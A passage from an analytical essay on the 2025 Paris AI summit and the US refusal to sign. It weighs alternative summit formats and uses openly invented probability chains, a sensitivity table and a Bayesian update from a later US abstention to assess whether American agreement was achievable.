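But the American rule ended when Trump revoked Biden's AI order, and his administration could have disregarded a signature from Paris just as easily. The US signatures from Bletchley and Seoul did not constrain it, so a third probably would not have either.

An earlier summit would have helped in one way. The new administration would not have faced a summit in its fourth week, and others would not have had an early public refusal to get used to. American officials might have faced their first such choice after the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which was more favorable to testing than Vance had been but no more favorable to global governance. The United States would have signed at the earlier summit, but under the previous administration, not the one whose cooperation people wanted to keep.

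### A technical meeting without a leaders' declaration

France could also have ended the summit with a chair's summary, which no government has to sign. Much of what it needed was already in place. According to the IEEE Computer Society, the week in Paris opened with two "Science Days" on 6 and 7 February, and British and OECD officials had gathered experts to discuss thresholds. France could have asked the institute network to present its joint tests at the Science Days. It could have chosen this plan as late as January. Even on the closing day, it could have announced a technical meeting for the spring.

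Velasco and colleagues recommended something similar, with meetings of ministers and specialists between the annual summits to follow up on earlier promises. The Trump administration would have had less reason to object, because comparing tests doesn't commit anyone to a rule. It might still have kept its experts at home, as it did in February.

Of the five alternatives, this one was the most likely to preserve technical work, but that work was in less danger than its supporters might think. The American institute and the network survived without it, and the institute's later troubles came from Washington. The format also has a drawback. Velasco and colleagues credited the involvement of national leaders with pushing companies to give safety more priority, and specialists comparing test results would not have had the same effect.

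### A chain of three probabilities

In *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021) put numbers on such guesses. They interviewed 15 experts and sorted American opinion on China into four schools of thought. They estimated how likely each school would consider five possible futures, then changed one past event at a time and estimated again. If Washington had pressed Taiwan to prepare its defences better, for example, the most worried school would have put the chance of China lashing out militarily at 32 per cent instead of 39. Changing several supposed turning points barely affected the forecasts.

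Scoblic and colleagues admit that the numbers were their own estimates of what experts believed and could not show what would have happened. They also cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's view that people who imagine a different past tend to undo whatever was unusual. France's summit was unusual because it followed two summits about safety, so it is tempting to imagine it differently whether or not it affected the outcome.

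The probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose France offers a safety text in February 2025, and there is a 30% chance that Washington negotiates seriously. If it does, there is a 50% chance that it finds the result acceptable and signs, and if it signs, there is a 40% chance that it is still taking part a year later. The chance of a signature is then 15% (0.3 × 0.5), and the chance that Washington signs and is still taking part a year later is 6% (0.15 × 0.4).

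The table changes one input at a time and leaves the other two alone.

| Input | Starting value | Result if 0.2 lower | Result if 0.3 higher | Result if certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington negotiates | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| The text is acceptable | 0.5 | 0.036 | 0.096 | 0.12 |
| Participation lasts a year | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.105 | 0.15 |

Adding the same number of percentage points to any one input raises the result most where the chance is lowest, which here is Washington's willingness to negotiate. Doubling any input would double the result. France had the most control over the text, where adding points helps least. Even a perfect text would have raised the result only to 0.12. Offering several texts could not have raised it above 0.3, because none of them could succeed if Washington would not negotiate.

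The result is also very uncertain, ranging from 0.006 with all three inputs at their lower values to about 0.34 with all three at their higher values. Someone who doubts every step will get a figure below 0.01, but someone who thinks the new administration was still open to persuasion can reasonably arrive at the top of the range.

A low product does not prove that the exit was inevitable, because any long chain of events looks improbable. Lebow imagines that Mozart lives to 65 and thereby prevents both world wars, and finds that five steps with even odds have only a 3 per cent chance of all happening. He warns against concluding from such figures that the actual outcome was overdetermined, since history could have changed in many other ways. The 0.06 covers only one route, in which the United States signs in Paris and then stays. The country could also have continued technical work without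 signing anything, as it did to some extent.

### What the November 2026 abstention adds

The Paris Call gives some evidence about whether a safety text could have won American agreement in 2025. The assumed starting probability that it could have is 0.3. The assumed probability that the United States would stay out of the Call is 0.4 if a safety text could have won agreement in 2025, and 0.9 if it could not.

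Out of 1,000 possible histories that fit these numbers, a safety text could have won agreement in 300, and the United States abstains in 120 of those. It also abstains in 630 of the other 700, for a total of 750 abstentions. Given that the United States abstained, the chance that a safety text could have succeeded therefore falls from 0.3 to 120/750, or 0.16.

That calculation treats the two years as more alike than they were. American policy had hardened by 2026, and the Paris Call was more demanding than a Bletchley-style text, so a government willing to sign a mild text in its first month might well have refused the Call. If such a government's chance of abstaining was 0.7 instead of 0.4, there would be 210 of these histories against the same 630, and the estimate would fall only to 0.25.

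The greater alarm about AI in 2026, however, is a reason to lower the 0.4, because it should have made a willing government more likely to sign. Lowering it to 0.3 would give a result of about 0.13. The hardening of policy and the more demanding text still seem more important, because the administration responded to the alarm mainly with its own measures. Bessent's attendance is also evidence that the government was not hostile to the whole subject, since a hostile government would have been less likely to send a cabinet member.

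The starting value matters more than any of this. The 0.3 is generous, because the chances of negotiation and an acceptable text gave only 0.15 in the first calculation. If we start from 0.15, the abstention lowers it to 0.07 with the original numbers and to 0.12 with the weaker evidence. Two people who disagreed about the administration before the Paris Call would therefore still disagree after it, mostly for the same reasons.
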